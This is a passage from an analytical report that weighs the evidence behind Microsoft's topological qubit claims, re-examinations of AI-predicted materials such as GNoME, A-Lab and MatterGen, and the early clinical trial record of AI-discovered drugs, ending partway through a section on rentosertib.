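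Delft asked independent experts to review the case. Choi reports that they concluded the group had selected data that showed the effect and omitted data that conflicted with it, but found no evidence that this was intentional. The experts thought the researchers had been carried away by enthusiasm. The retraction removed the evidence for Majorana modes in these wires but did not rule them out. Frolov also disputes the test, since a good deal of theory suggests that a Majorana mode need not produce the exact value.

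The second retracted paper, published in *Nature* in 2017, described how to grow networks of crossing wires in which Majorana modes might one day change places. Frolov and Mourik questioned its electrical measurements, and the authors retracted it in 2022. Another Delft paper on similar wires stayed in print with a correction. Mourik and another of its authors, the physicist Kun Zuo, had their names removed because they thought the correction did not deal with the problems in the data.

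The third major dispute was over a 2020 paper in *Science*, in which Charles Marcus's group in Copenhagen reported signs of Majorana modes in wires completely surrounded by aluminium. In 2021, after complaints that the published data did not represent everything the group had measured, *Science* attached an expression of concern, a warning that the paper may be unreliable. The journal replaced the warning with a correction in 2025. Marcus took this to mean that the paper's conclusions stood, while Frolov thought the journal should have retracted it. The editors evidently did not see enough reason to retract the paper, but their decision does not show that the signals came from Majorana modes.

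### Work done outside Microsoft's laboratories

Microsoft says that others did the retracted work, outside its laboratories. This is a fair description of the two *Nature* papers, but Microsoft helped pay for the research, and the head of the Delft group, Leo Kouwenhoven, had joined the company in 2016. Marcus, in Copenhagen, also led a Microsoft laboratory at the time of the *Science* paper.

The company's better argument is that its later work doesn't depend on the retracted papers. It said so in 2021, according to Choi, and its newer devices use a different semiconductor, indium arsenide instead of indium antimonide. An error in the Delft data is therefore little evidence about whether the newer devices work. But it does show that capable physicists in this field can unintentionally select data that produce a Majorana signal, which is a reason to ask for complete data. Microsoft's own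 staff wrote the papers now in dispute, so where the older work was done doesn't affect the criticism of them.

### The topological gap protocol

Microsoft's answer to this history was a fixed procedure, the topological gap protocol, intended to take human judgement out of deciding which signals count. It looks for two effects that should occur together in a wire with Majorana modes:

1. Conductance peaks at zero voltage should appear at both ends of the wire under the same settings, since a defect at one end would normally produce a peak only there.
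2. The wire's energy gap, which is the least energy needed to disturb its superconducting state, should close and then reopen as the magnetic field rises. Experimenters detect this by sending a signal in at one end and measuring what comes out at the other.

Software then marks the combinations of voltage and magnetic field at which a wire passes. In a 2023 paper in *Physical Review B*, Microsoft reported that several devices had passed. It estimated from simulations of imperfect wires that fewer than 8% of passes would be false. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulations, and it assumes that the company runs the protocol the same way on real wires as on simulated ones.

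Ordinary states can in principle pass both parts. A group in Basel that included Henry Legg, now at the University of St Andrews, calculated that a series of Andreev states along a wire could imitate the reopening of the gap. Sankar Das Sarma and Haining Pan disputed the interpretation of this result. Hess, Legg and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to "Comment on 'Trivial Andreev Band Mimicking Topological Bulk Gap Reopening'"* that the two critics had reproduced the group's key results. Microsoft accepts that false positives happen, but its researcher Roman Lutchyn said in March 2025 that they were negligibly rare (Rini, *Microsoft's Claim of a Topological Qubit Faces Tough Questions*).

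Legg made a different and more damaging objection that month, arguing that the protocol can give different answers for the same data depending on how wide a range of magnetic fields and voltages the software analyses. He also found that Microsoft had used very different ranges, even for measurements of the same device, and that it had defined the gap inconsistently. If he is right, the 8% figure applies at most to one way of running the protocol, and trying several ranges gives a device several chances to pass.

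This is a version of the problem of choosing an analysis after seeing the data, and the same remedies apply. Microsoft could fix the ranges before measuring a device, or report how often the device passes across all reasonable ranges.

### Majorana 1

On 19 February 2025, Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it described as the world's first chip powered by topological qubits, which are built on Majorana modes. The chip was supposed to hold eight such qubits. The company said the technology could lead to useful quantum computers in "years, not decades". A paper with more than 160 authors appeared in *Nature* the same day. Ball (2025) pointed out in *Experts weigh in on Microsoft's topological qubit claim* that the claim to have made a topological qubit appeared in the press release but not in the paper.

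The difference is unusually well documented, because *Nature* published the referees' reports with a note from its editors. According to Rini, the editors wrote that the results were not evidence for topological modes, and that the work offered a platform for manipulating such modes in the future. The note was published on the same day Microsoft told the public that it had topological qubits, which would need those modes.

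The paper made the narrower claim that the researchers had measured the parity of a single wire. They connected the wire to quantum dots, tiny regions that hold a few electrons. An electron could move between the dots directly or through the wire, and the two routes interfered in a way that depended on the wire's parity. The interference changed the dots' quantum capacitance, a measure of how easily charge moves in response to a voltage. The capacitance switched between two values, as it should if the parity was flipping between even and odd. The paper discussed both topological and ordinary explanations. Microsoft's conference abstract, *Towards topological quantum computing using InAs-Al hybrid devices*, just as cautiously described the design as compatible with future tests of Majorana behaviour.

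A complete qubit in Microsoft's design has two wires joined in an H shape, with a Majorana mode at each of the four ends. It needs two kinds of measurement, a Z measurement of one wire's parity and an X measurement of a parity shared between the two wires. The *Nature* paper reported only the Z measurement, which is why an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) said that Microsoft had built roughly half of one qubit.

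Chetan Nayak, who leads Microsoft's quantum hardware work, promised to present the missing evidence in March 2025 at the American Physical Society's meeting in Anaheim, California. The X measurements he showed there looked like random noise. He said that the two values weren't visible to the naked eye but that a statistical analysis revealed them. Eun-Ah Kim of Cornell University, who had hoped to see an obvious signal, also questioned the method of analysis, according to Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*.

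Not all the physicists who spoke to Science News agreed with Legg, who called such claims a "fairytale", or with Frolov, who saw only noise. Kartiek Agarwal of Argonne National Laboratory considered the gap protocol sound and saw positive signs, but thought it premature to call the device a qubit. Das Sarma found the Z measurement persuasive and praised Microsoft for making much cleaner wires, though he thought defects still had to fall by another factor of two. Even physicists who liked the approach mostly thought Microsoft had announced the qubit too early.

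Microsoft reported both measurements from an H-shaped device in a preprint that summer. The Z parity lasted about 12 thousandths of a second before flipping, but the X parity lasted only about 15 millionths. The researchers acknowledged that finely tuned ordinary systems could in principle produce the same readings, according to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft Shows Distinct Parity Lifetimes in Topological Qubit Prototype*.

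### Majorana 2

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced a second chip, Majorana 2, in which lead replaces aluminium as the superconductor. Its Z parity lasted more than 20 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 thousandths of a second in the aluminium devices, according to PostQuantum (2026), a specialist blog. Microsoft also brought forward its target for a scalable quantum computer from 2033 to 2029.

According to the blog, the improvement in materials is real and measurable, and an increase of more than a thousandfold would be impressive whatever the state turns out to be. But lead is a much stronger superconductor than aluminium and should keep stray electrons out of an ordinary trapped state too, so a long Z lifetime does little to show that the state is a Majorana mode. A useful qubit also needs a long X lifetime, which was by far the shorter of the two in the 2025 device.

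Legg complained that the data seemed to cover only a few examples, all from the same device. He said in Scientific American's *Microsoft’s new quantum computer chip has a fundamental problem* that a striking result can be a random artefact that no other device ever shows. Readers would need to know how many devices Microsoft made and tuned before it chose that one. The evidence was again a preprint. The previous summer's preprint was still unpublished, and Frolov took this as a sign that leading journals had rejected it, though that is only a guess.

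### The critique in *Nature*

Three weeks later, on 24 June, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg alongside a reply from Microsoft. The critique is about the February 2025 paper on measuring the parity of a single wire, so it does not directly address Majorana 2, although Nellis, reporting for Reuters, described the 2025 paper as central to all of Microsoft's later quantum work. News reports disagreed about which paper was critiqued. Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up* described it as a *Nature* paper published earlier that month, but Microsoft's paper that month was the Majorana 2 preprint.

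Legg (2025) had already set out the core of the argument in a preprint, *Comment on “Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices”*. Legg argued that measuring a superconductor's parity requires an energy gap, and that Microsoft relied on the gap protocol to show there was one. Depending on the measurement ranges, the protocol could classify the regions where Microsoft measured parity as either gapped or gapless.

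The University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026) lists further charges from the published critique. According to the critique, Microsoft showed only the protocol's favourable results, and errors in its code hid other regions of voltage and magnetic field, even though referees had asked for checks there. The raw conductance data, which Microsoft's paper left out, look to Legg like a disordered wire containing accidental quantum dots, which might explain the switching without any Majorana modes. The list comes from a press release by Legg's own university, so it presents his case at its strongest.

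Microsoft called the coding errors minor, according to Slashdot's *Boffin Claims Microsoft's 'Quantum Leap' Is Invalid Due To 'Basic Python Errors'*. The company's researchers had answered the earlier preprints in *Response to recent comments on Phys. Rev. B 107, 245423 (2023)* (2025), writing that the conductance data, analysed with the gap protocol, do show a gap, and that separate measurements show little disorder. They also argued that a system without a gap could not have produced the capacitance readings.

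The appeal to the protocol is circular because Legg disputes the protocol itself. The capacitance readings are better evidence, since they come from a different kind of measurement. They suggest that something in the device switches between two long-lived states, but an accidental quantum dot might also do that. Researchers could test this by looking for the same switching at settings where there should be no Majorana modes. If it appeared there too, it would be poor evidence for them. Microsoft's researchers conceded that they had not measured parity at every setting and wrote that an exhaustive survey had not been their aim. It would still be reasonable to ask for a few well-chosen controls, which would take much less work than a survey.

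Microsoft now describes the protocol as a "practical tuning tool", according to ChannelNews' *Questions Raised Over Microsoft Quantum Computing Claims*. That is a sensible use, because a tool for finding promising settings can save time even if it is wrong fairly often. But this is a much weaker claim than Microsoft made in 2023, when it presented a pass as strong evidence of Majorana modes. If the protocol only finds promising settings, evidence of Majorana modes must come from the parity measurements, and *Nature*'s editors had already written that the measurements in the 2025 paper did not provide it.

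Frolov told Scientific American that the paper probably needed to be retracted, but Nellis reported that it would not be. The exchange in *Nature* at least put the objections and the reply next to the paper for later readers to find.

### DARPA's private evaluation

In response to the critique, Nayak told Scientific American that the military research agency DARPA had moved Microsoft into the final phase of its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative after a team of experts evaluated the company's results, including proprietary ones. The programme aims to find out whether any company's approach could produce a useful quantum computer by 2033. In September 2026 Microsoft agreed to give DARPA on-site access to its latest hardware at a new research centre in Maryland, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *DARPA is about to get close to Microsoft's biggest quantum gamble yet*.

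DARPA's review deserves some weight because its experts did not make the claim themselves and have seen data that Legg has not. Nayak has acknowledged that Microsoft cannot share everything with other physicists, so a confidential review may be the only way for anyone outside the company to see the full evidence.

But DARPA has not published its findings, and the public knows about them mainly from Microsoft. DARPA's programme evaluates whether Microsoft's plan could lead to a useful machine, and a reviewer could reasonably think the plan worth pursuing while doubting that the present devices contain Majorana modes. Once outsiders could read the FDA's rejection letters, the agency's reasons often looked different from the companies' accounts, but nobody outside can yet compare DARPA's findings with Microsoft's account.

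### Grading the claims

| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wires in Delft showed the exact conductance of a Majorana mode (2018) | Overturned | The authors withdrew it |
| Electrical results from networks of wires (2017) | Overturned | The authors withdrew the paper |
| Fully coated wires showed signs of Majorana modes (2020) | Unresolved | *Science* corrected the paper, and critics still reject it |
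| The gap protocol rarely passes an ordinary wire (2023) | Unresolved | Legg finds that the result depends on the range analysed, and Microsoft disagrees |
| Microsoft measured the parity of a superconducting wire (February 2025) | Unresolved | The dispute is over whether the wire had a gap |
| Majorana 1 contains topological qubits (February 2025) | Unresolved | No peer-reviewed paper shows one |
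| Majorana 2 keeps its Z parity for more than 20 seconds (June 2026) | Unresolved | Nobody outside Microsoft has published a test |

The dispute is unresolved, but the two sides are not equally likely to be right. Microsoft has made a strong claim about Majorana 1 and so far has supported it with one disputed measurement and one very noisy one. Jason Zander, the executive in charge of Microsoft's quantum work, acknowledged that the company had to prove that Majorana modes are real, whereas Bell Labs could invent the transistor without first proving that electrons exist. It is too early to judge the forecast of a scalable machine by 2029.

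### Fusion

Javad Shabani of New York University told Rini that he would need to see an experiment such as fusion, in which physicists bring two Majorana modes together and measure their shared parity. In Microsoft's device, they would do this by measuring Z to put each wire in a known state, then X, then Z again. Theory predicts that X will come out even or odd at random, with equal probability. The second Z result should then also be random, whereas repeating Z without measuring X in between should give the same result every time.

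An ordinary qubit can behave this way too, so the experiment needs controls. The results should not change when experimenters change the voltage near one end of a wire. The error caused by overlap should fall exponentially as the wires get longer, and the effect should vanish at settings where theory rules out Majorana modes. Microsoft would have to show all this in several devices, tuned by a rule fixed in advance, and publish the complete data, including data from the devices that failed.

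An easier check would be to measure the wire's electric charge at the same time as its parity. Two separated Majorana modes should have almost the same charge whether the parity is even or odd, while the charge of an accidental quantum dot would usually differ between the two. QuTech (2026), a research institute in Delft, did this with a different kind of device. Near the operating point, the charge sensor showed little or no response, while the capacitance signal clearly separated even from odd. This supports Microsoft's general method of reading parity but doesn't show what is in Microsoft's own wires. A similar result in those wires would rule out many ordinary explanations, though probably not all of them. Microsoft could run this check before the X signal is clear enough for fusion.

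## AI-predicted materials re-examined by chemists

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystals. Chemists can't check that many one by one, so they have checked samples. They mainly question whether the crystals can exist in the predicted form and whether some were already known.

### How GNoME works

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, described a system called GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) that searches for new ones in four steps:

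1. It generates candidates, mostly by taking known crystals and replacing some or all of the atoms of one element with another.
2. A neural network predicts each candidate's energy from its atoms and the distances between neighbours.
3. The most promising candidates go through density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation that is slower but more reliable.
4. GNoME keeps the structures whose energy puts them on or below a stability boundary called the convex hull.

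The quantum-mechanical results also serve as training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of candidates that passed the calculation rose from under 6% to over 80%.

The convex hull test counts a compound as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other materials. Suppose elements A and B have an energy of zero and a known compound AB has an energy of −100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. A candidate A₃B contains the same atoms as AB plus two spare atoms of A, and that mixture averages −50 meV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −60 meV per atom, it is lower than the mixture and counts as stable. But if someone then finds a compound A₂B at −100, the lowest-energy alternative becomes A₂B plus one spare atom of A, which averages −75, and A₃B no longer counts as stable.

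Most of the structures GNoME predicted were stable compared with those in older databases, but not once they were also compared with each other.

| Stage | Structures |
|---|---|
| Candidates generated | More than 1 billion |
| Stable compared with older databases | 2.2 million |
| Stable once the new structures also compete with each other | 381,000 |
| Matched by crystals that other laboratories made independently | 736 |

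The last figure is good evidence that GNoME can find real crystals, because GNoME worked from databases saved in 2021 and other scientists made the crystals without its help. The figure is only about 0.2% of the 381,000, but that is not a success rate, since nobody has tried to make most of them. We also do not know how many predicted crystals chemists have tried and failed to make, because they seldom publish failures.

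Merchant and colleagues also repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate method, and 84% of the compounds with two or three elements that were first calculated to be stable were still stable. This supports the calculated energies, but those energies are for crystals at absolute zero.

### "Nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge"

In the company's blog post, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) called the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". They did not show how they arrived at this figure, but they wrote that computational projects had found 28,000 new materials in the previous decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take 786 years. If they calculated it this way, the figure compares GNoME's rate of discovery with that of earlier computational projects. It also counts about 1.8 million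 structures that GNoME's own final boundary excludes. The same calculation with the remaining 381,000 gives 136 years.

The post also said that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity", but the paper did not measure technological viability. The closest it came was a computational screen for possible uses, which found 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries. In the paper, the researchers listed the effects of disorder and whether anyone could make the crystals among the open problems. The post also called the 380,000 most stable crystals "promising candidates" for synthesis, which is a much better description.

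### Ten compounds out of 384,870

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the first 250 entries of a smaller public selection, then 10 compounds picked at random from the full list of 384,870. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once.

Cheetham and Seshadri found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for each of the ten. Ten matches out of ten suggest, with 95% confidence, that at least 74% of the full list has a known counterpart. A new compound can have a known structure, which weakens the criticism, and they acknowledge that chemists rarely find an entirely new type of structure.

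The greater problem is that the known crystals were usually more symmetrical than the predicted ones. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, an entry from the smaller selection, GNoME puts the terbium and samarium atoms on separate sites. The two metals have the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly share the sites at random, which chemists call disorder. The compound would then have the same structure as a lanthanum compound known since at least 1960.

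Cheetham and Seshadri also found signs of artificial ordering across the whole list, so their case rests on more than ten compounds. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they account for about a third of its entries. Of the 24 most common types among known crystals, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of known crystals. About 11% of GNoME's entries contain a radioactive element such as actinium or plutonium, so they are unlikely to be used in batteries.

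The two chemists argued that a compound only becomes a "material" once it has a use, and that GNoME had therefore not reported any new materials. This objection is mostly about how to define the word. They thought the underlying approach was sound and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not yet found one. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in April 2024 that it stood by the paper's claims, and pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other laboratories had made. Those crystals confirm some of the predictions but do not establish what proportion of the list is real.

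### How much of the list would be disordered

Researchers can train a classifier on known crystals to judge from a chemical formula whether elements will share sites, which is a form of disorder. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes using such classifiers to estimate the amount of disorder in computed databases. One estimate is that 80–84% of GNoME's predicted compounds would probably be disordered in practice. About half of the known crystals in the main experimental database have some disorder.

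*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a cruder check of GNoME's four-element compounds that a different model classified as possible to make. Of the 45,195 that contain three or more metals, 39,067 (86%) include at least two metals whose atoms differ in size by less than 15%. Metals this similar in size can often occupy the same sites in a crystal, but not always.

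A disordered compound may still be new and useful, but its properties may differ from those predicted, and several predicted ordered compounds can turn out to be the same disordered one. The compound may also already be known. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) explains that discovery systems routinely label ordered versions of known disordered compounds as novel because the databases they search omit the disordered ones.

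Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested a disorder classifier in the laboratory. They chose 34 three-element compounds listed as stable or nearly stable in public databases other than GNoME's, and melted the ingredients of each together in an electric arc. The classifier had rated 14 of the compounds more likely than not to be disordered. None of the 14 formed the predicted crystal, and nine formed disordered structures related to it.

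Only 8 of the 34 formed the predicted structure or another ordered arrangement of the same atoms, and other chemists had already reported three of the eight. Three were entirely new compounds. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 are stable according to one and unstable according to another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found a filter that would have helped. Eleven of their targets passed this filter because they had a low predicted chance of disorder, lay below the stability boundary in one large database and were stable in a simulation of atomic vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers chose the filter after seeing the results, so it still needs testing on new compounds.

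A compound that fails to form in one kind of furnace may form in another, and success rates vary widely with the choice of targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of the 16 compounds it attempted from a single well-understood chemical family, and another that made none of 15. Nobody knows what the rate would be for GNoME. Even a rate of 3 in 34 would mean about 34,000 new compounds in its list of 381,000. That would be a remarkable number, though chemists would still have to test the list to find them.

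### Duplicate structures

*Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 story in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reported another problem. Critics said that databases of crystals, including computer-generated ones, list many structures more than once, and some called for the GNoME paper to be retracted.

Duplicates are easy to miss because the same crystal has many correct descriptions. Software usually describes a crystal by its smallest repeating block, and a tiny shift in the atoms can change which block it picks, so two copies of a crystal can look quite different. Vitaliy Kurlin's group at the University of Liverpool instead compares the positions of the atoms directly. *The Crystal Isometry Principle has made transparent the black boxes* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2024) criticised both GNoME and the robotic laboratory described below. A talk in July 2026, *Data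 Science exposed thousands of exact duplicates in high-profile structural databases*, covered GNoME and the main public collection of protein structures.

Database curators have defended repeated entries in experimental collections. In *Duplicate dilemma*, Johnson, Bruno and colleagues gave the example of ROY, a compound famous for forming many different crystals, which has more than 90 measurements in their database. Kurlin, in a reply also titled *Duplicate dilemma*, complained that they had not defined a crystal structure. Unlike repeated measurements, which are useful to other scientists, a repeated prediction only adds to the total.

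Still, duplicates alone seem a weak reason to retract the paper. Even 10,000 would make up less than 3% of GNoME's stable list, whereas disorder may affect most of it. The claim of an "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" is better described as narrowed. GNoME produced a long list of candidates. Hundreds are real, but an unknown and probably large share would not form as predicted.

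### A-Lab's 41 new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) appeared in *Nature* on the same day as the GNoME paper, and two Google DeepMind researchers were among its authors. It reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database, and the team used Google DeepMind's database only to cross-check them. A-Lab's results therefore do not directly test GNoME's list, although Merchant and Cubuk presented them as an example of what "our AI predictions" could do.

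A-Lab's robots mix powders, heat them and scan the product with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target material and tries another recipe if the target makes up less than half of the sample.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the X-ray patterns of those 41 compounds and two more that had needed human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. A-Lab had classed 36 of them as full successes, and among these the reanalysis found:

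- 24 with no evidence of the predicted order, where chemists already knew a disordered version;
- 18 where the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to prove anything;
- 8 where the researchers had fitted a different structure from the one predicted;
- 3 that were already in the main database of known crystals.

Many compounds had more than one of these faults. Leeman and colleagues lacked the raw data, so they reconstructed the patterns from the published graphs. They did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

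### How a known oxide passed for a new one

One of the two compounds that needed human help was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. The robots had failed to make it, but the researchers counted it as a success after they reground the powder and heated it again.

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the crystal structure of table salt, and they mix in any proportion. In these mixtures, which chemists have studied for years, the magnesium and nickel atoms are scattered at random over the metal sites. The predicted crystal was an ordered version, with nickel at the corners of each small cube and magnesium at the centres of the faces, giving three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom.

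This ordering would add an X-ray peak at an angle of about 21 degrees, but A-Lab's pattern does not have one. The size of the cube also matches the ordinary mixture. Its edge is 4.203 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 4.214 in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The edge shortens almost linearly as nickel replaces magnesium, so the measured length implies about 26% nickel, close to the recipe's 25%. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made the well-known mixture.

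The prediction went wrong because the calculation puts exactly one atom on each site and ignores temperature. In a furnace, heat favours random arrangements because there are so many of them. For this oxide, the textbook formula for ideal mixing gives the advantage of randomness at 1,000 °C:

**½ × kT × (−¾ ln ¾ − ¼ ln ¼) ≈ 31 meV per atom**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and the ½ is there because only half the atoms are metal. At that temperature, the ordered crystal would be more stable than the random mixture only if its energy were more than 31 meV per atom lower.

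X-rays cannot always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered one. In another target, MgTi₂NiO₆, order would barely change the heights of the peaks and would add no new ones. Leeman and colleagues did not prove that this sample was disordered. They argued that anyone who claims a new compound must first rule out the known one, which is surely right when the known one explains the data just as well.

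### The 2026 correction

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the A-Lab paper in January 2026, more than two years after publication. In *Author Correction*, they wrote that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that they had included in the platform's training data by mistake. They reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive, and outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis. They also changed "novel materials" in the title to "inorganic materials".

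The 36 confirmed successes are consistent with the finding that nothing was new, because the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That is a reasonable standard for a robot built to work out unfamiliar recipes, and making 36 of 57 targets in 17 days is impressive. But few readers of the original title would have guessed that "novel" meant new to the software. The claim of 41 new materials has been overturned, while the claim that the robots can make most of their targets has so far survived in a slightly narrower form.

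### MatterGen's showcase compound

Unlike GNoME, Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a desired property and generates crystals that should have it. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators, and gradually moves randomly placed atoms into a plausible arrangement. When Microsoft published it in *Nature* in January 2025, the main example was TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The researchers had set a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory in Shenzhen made the compound and measured 169, about 16% below the target.

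In the sample, tantalum and chromium shared sites, although MatterGen had predicted that they would occupy separate ones. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made a disordered form of the compound in 1971. Critics add that the known compound was in MatterGen's training data. The oversight is more surprising because Microsoft had announced a new method of comparing structures that was supposed to account for this kind of disorder.

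In Microsoft's defence, the experiment tested whether the model could deliver a chosen property, and the measured stiffness was fairly close to the target. The ordered crystal may also be new, if it can be made. But the stiffness result is less impressive if the compound was in the training data, since the model may have reproduced a suitable crystal instead of generating a new one. The claim that the laboratory made a new material looks overturned, and the broader claim that MatterGen can design materials to order needs evidence from more than one compound.

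### The 44% preprint

The most quoted figure for what AI does for materials research inside a company came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a preprint that an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted in November 2024. It described an experiment in which a large American company supposedly introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in random order, and those who had it discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

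The preprint attracted wide press coverage and praise from prominent economists. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the preprint to be withdrawn. The claim counts as overturned, although no company had made it. The preprint never named the company where the experiment was supposed to have taken place, so readers could not ask the company whether it had.

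## Drug and vaccine claims tested in clinical trials

Checking a claim about a drug requires patients and takes years, whereas chemists can check a predicted crystal with a furnace and an X-ray machine. But clinical trials are among the strictest tests that any company's scientific claim has to face, because regulators rarely let a company sell a new drug until trials have shown that it works.

Trials normally come in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find out what dose they can tolerate and how long the drug stays in the body. An ineffective drug can pass this phase as long as people tolerate it. In Phase II, researchers test the drug in dozens to hundreds of patients, looking for early signs that it works. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a group large enough to show whether patients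 benefit.

Most drugs fail during development. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) reports failure rates for cancer drugs between 2017 and 2025. Based on those rates, 35.3% passed Phase I, 20.8% of those passed Phase II, and 56.3% of the remainder passed Phase III, which gives a drug entering Phase I a 4.1% chance of passing all three.

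### What trial registers count

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance, and a 2007 US law requires companies to register most trials beyond Phase I. Each registered trial has a numbered public entry, so if a company starts ten Phase II trials and announces one success, outsiders can look up the other nine.

Trial registers leave out every molecule that a company abandoned in the laboratory. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026) reports that many AI-discovered candidates fail before they reach clinical testing. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2026) adds that researchers markedly underreport AI predictions that fail on new cases. The US law also exempts Phase I trials, so a company can keep a failed Phase I trial quiet more easily than a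 failed Phase II trial.

### How often AI-discovered drugs pass

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) published the first count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, which followed the drugs and vaccines of biotechnology companies built around AI. The table compares their results with the averages for the whole industry between 2011 and 2020, which the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade association, calculated.

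| | AI-discovered molecules that succeeded | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 69–96% | 52% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17–69% | 29% |

Chance alone doesn't explain the Phase I result well, but it could easily explain the Phase II result. If ten drugs each had the industry's usual 29% chance of success, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least four would succeed. It would take about 140 completed programmes to distinguish a true success rate of 40% from one of 29%.

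The Phase I figure has other weaknesses. Several of the researchers worked for Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies on AI, and they relied largely on what companies had disclosed. If companies had left five failures undisclosed, the true rate would be 21 of 29, or 72%. The rate also depends on which diseases the drugs treat, because cancer drugs pass Phase I much less often than others. A company that develops few cancer drugs therefore tends to beat the industry average with or without AI.

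The label "AI-discovered" also covers very different uses of AI. Jayatunga and colleagues selected companies that describe AI as central to their work. One such company might use AI to find a new biological target (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on), while another might use it to adjust a drug for a target that chemists have studied for decades. A drug for a familiar target is less risky in Phase I because earlier drugs have already shown the effects of acting on that target.

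The data company IQVIA tried to address some of these problems by comparing small companies with each other and checking that each programme had really used AI. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes passed Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher share than at similar firms. In Phase II, their success rate was about the same as at those firms. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, so IQVIA's comparison does not resolve that objection.

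Roland describes the sample as relatively small but does not give its size, which greatly affects how precise the 75% figure is. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91% if the figure means 9 of 12 programmes, but from 66% to 83% if it means 75 of 100.

A higher Phase I success rate is valuable only if the extra drugs that pass are as good as the others. If AI raised the rate for cancer drugs from 35.3% to 75% and changed nothing else, the chance of getting through all three phases would rise from 4.1% to 8.8%. But if AI merely made useless drugs easier to tolerate, they would fail in Phase II instead. Roland argues that this would have lowered the Phase II success rate, which did not drop. That is a good argument, though a modest drop would be hard to detect in a small sample.

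Khairil and colleagues put the chance of approval for AI-assisted drugs within the usual industry range of about 8–12%. Stańczak and Niazi wrote in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (October 2026) that AI had not yet reduced the rate at which drugs fail in trials. IQVIA found too few AI-enabled programmes in Phase III to analyse, so it is early to expect an improvement. For now, the individual drugs are more informative than the averages.

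### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, the drug AI enthusiasts mention most, was developed by Insilico Medicine, now listed in Hong Kong. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used its software to pick a protein called TNIK as a target and its generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reported that this work, up to the choice of a molecule to develop, took roughly 18 months, and that 78 healthy volunteers had taken part in a Phase I trial. A widely repeated cost of about $150,000 also comes from the company, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises readers to treat it with caution.

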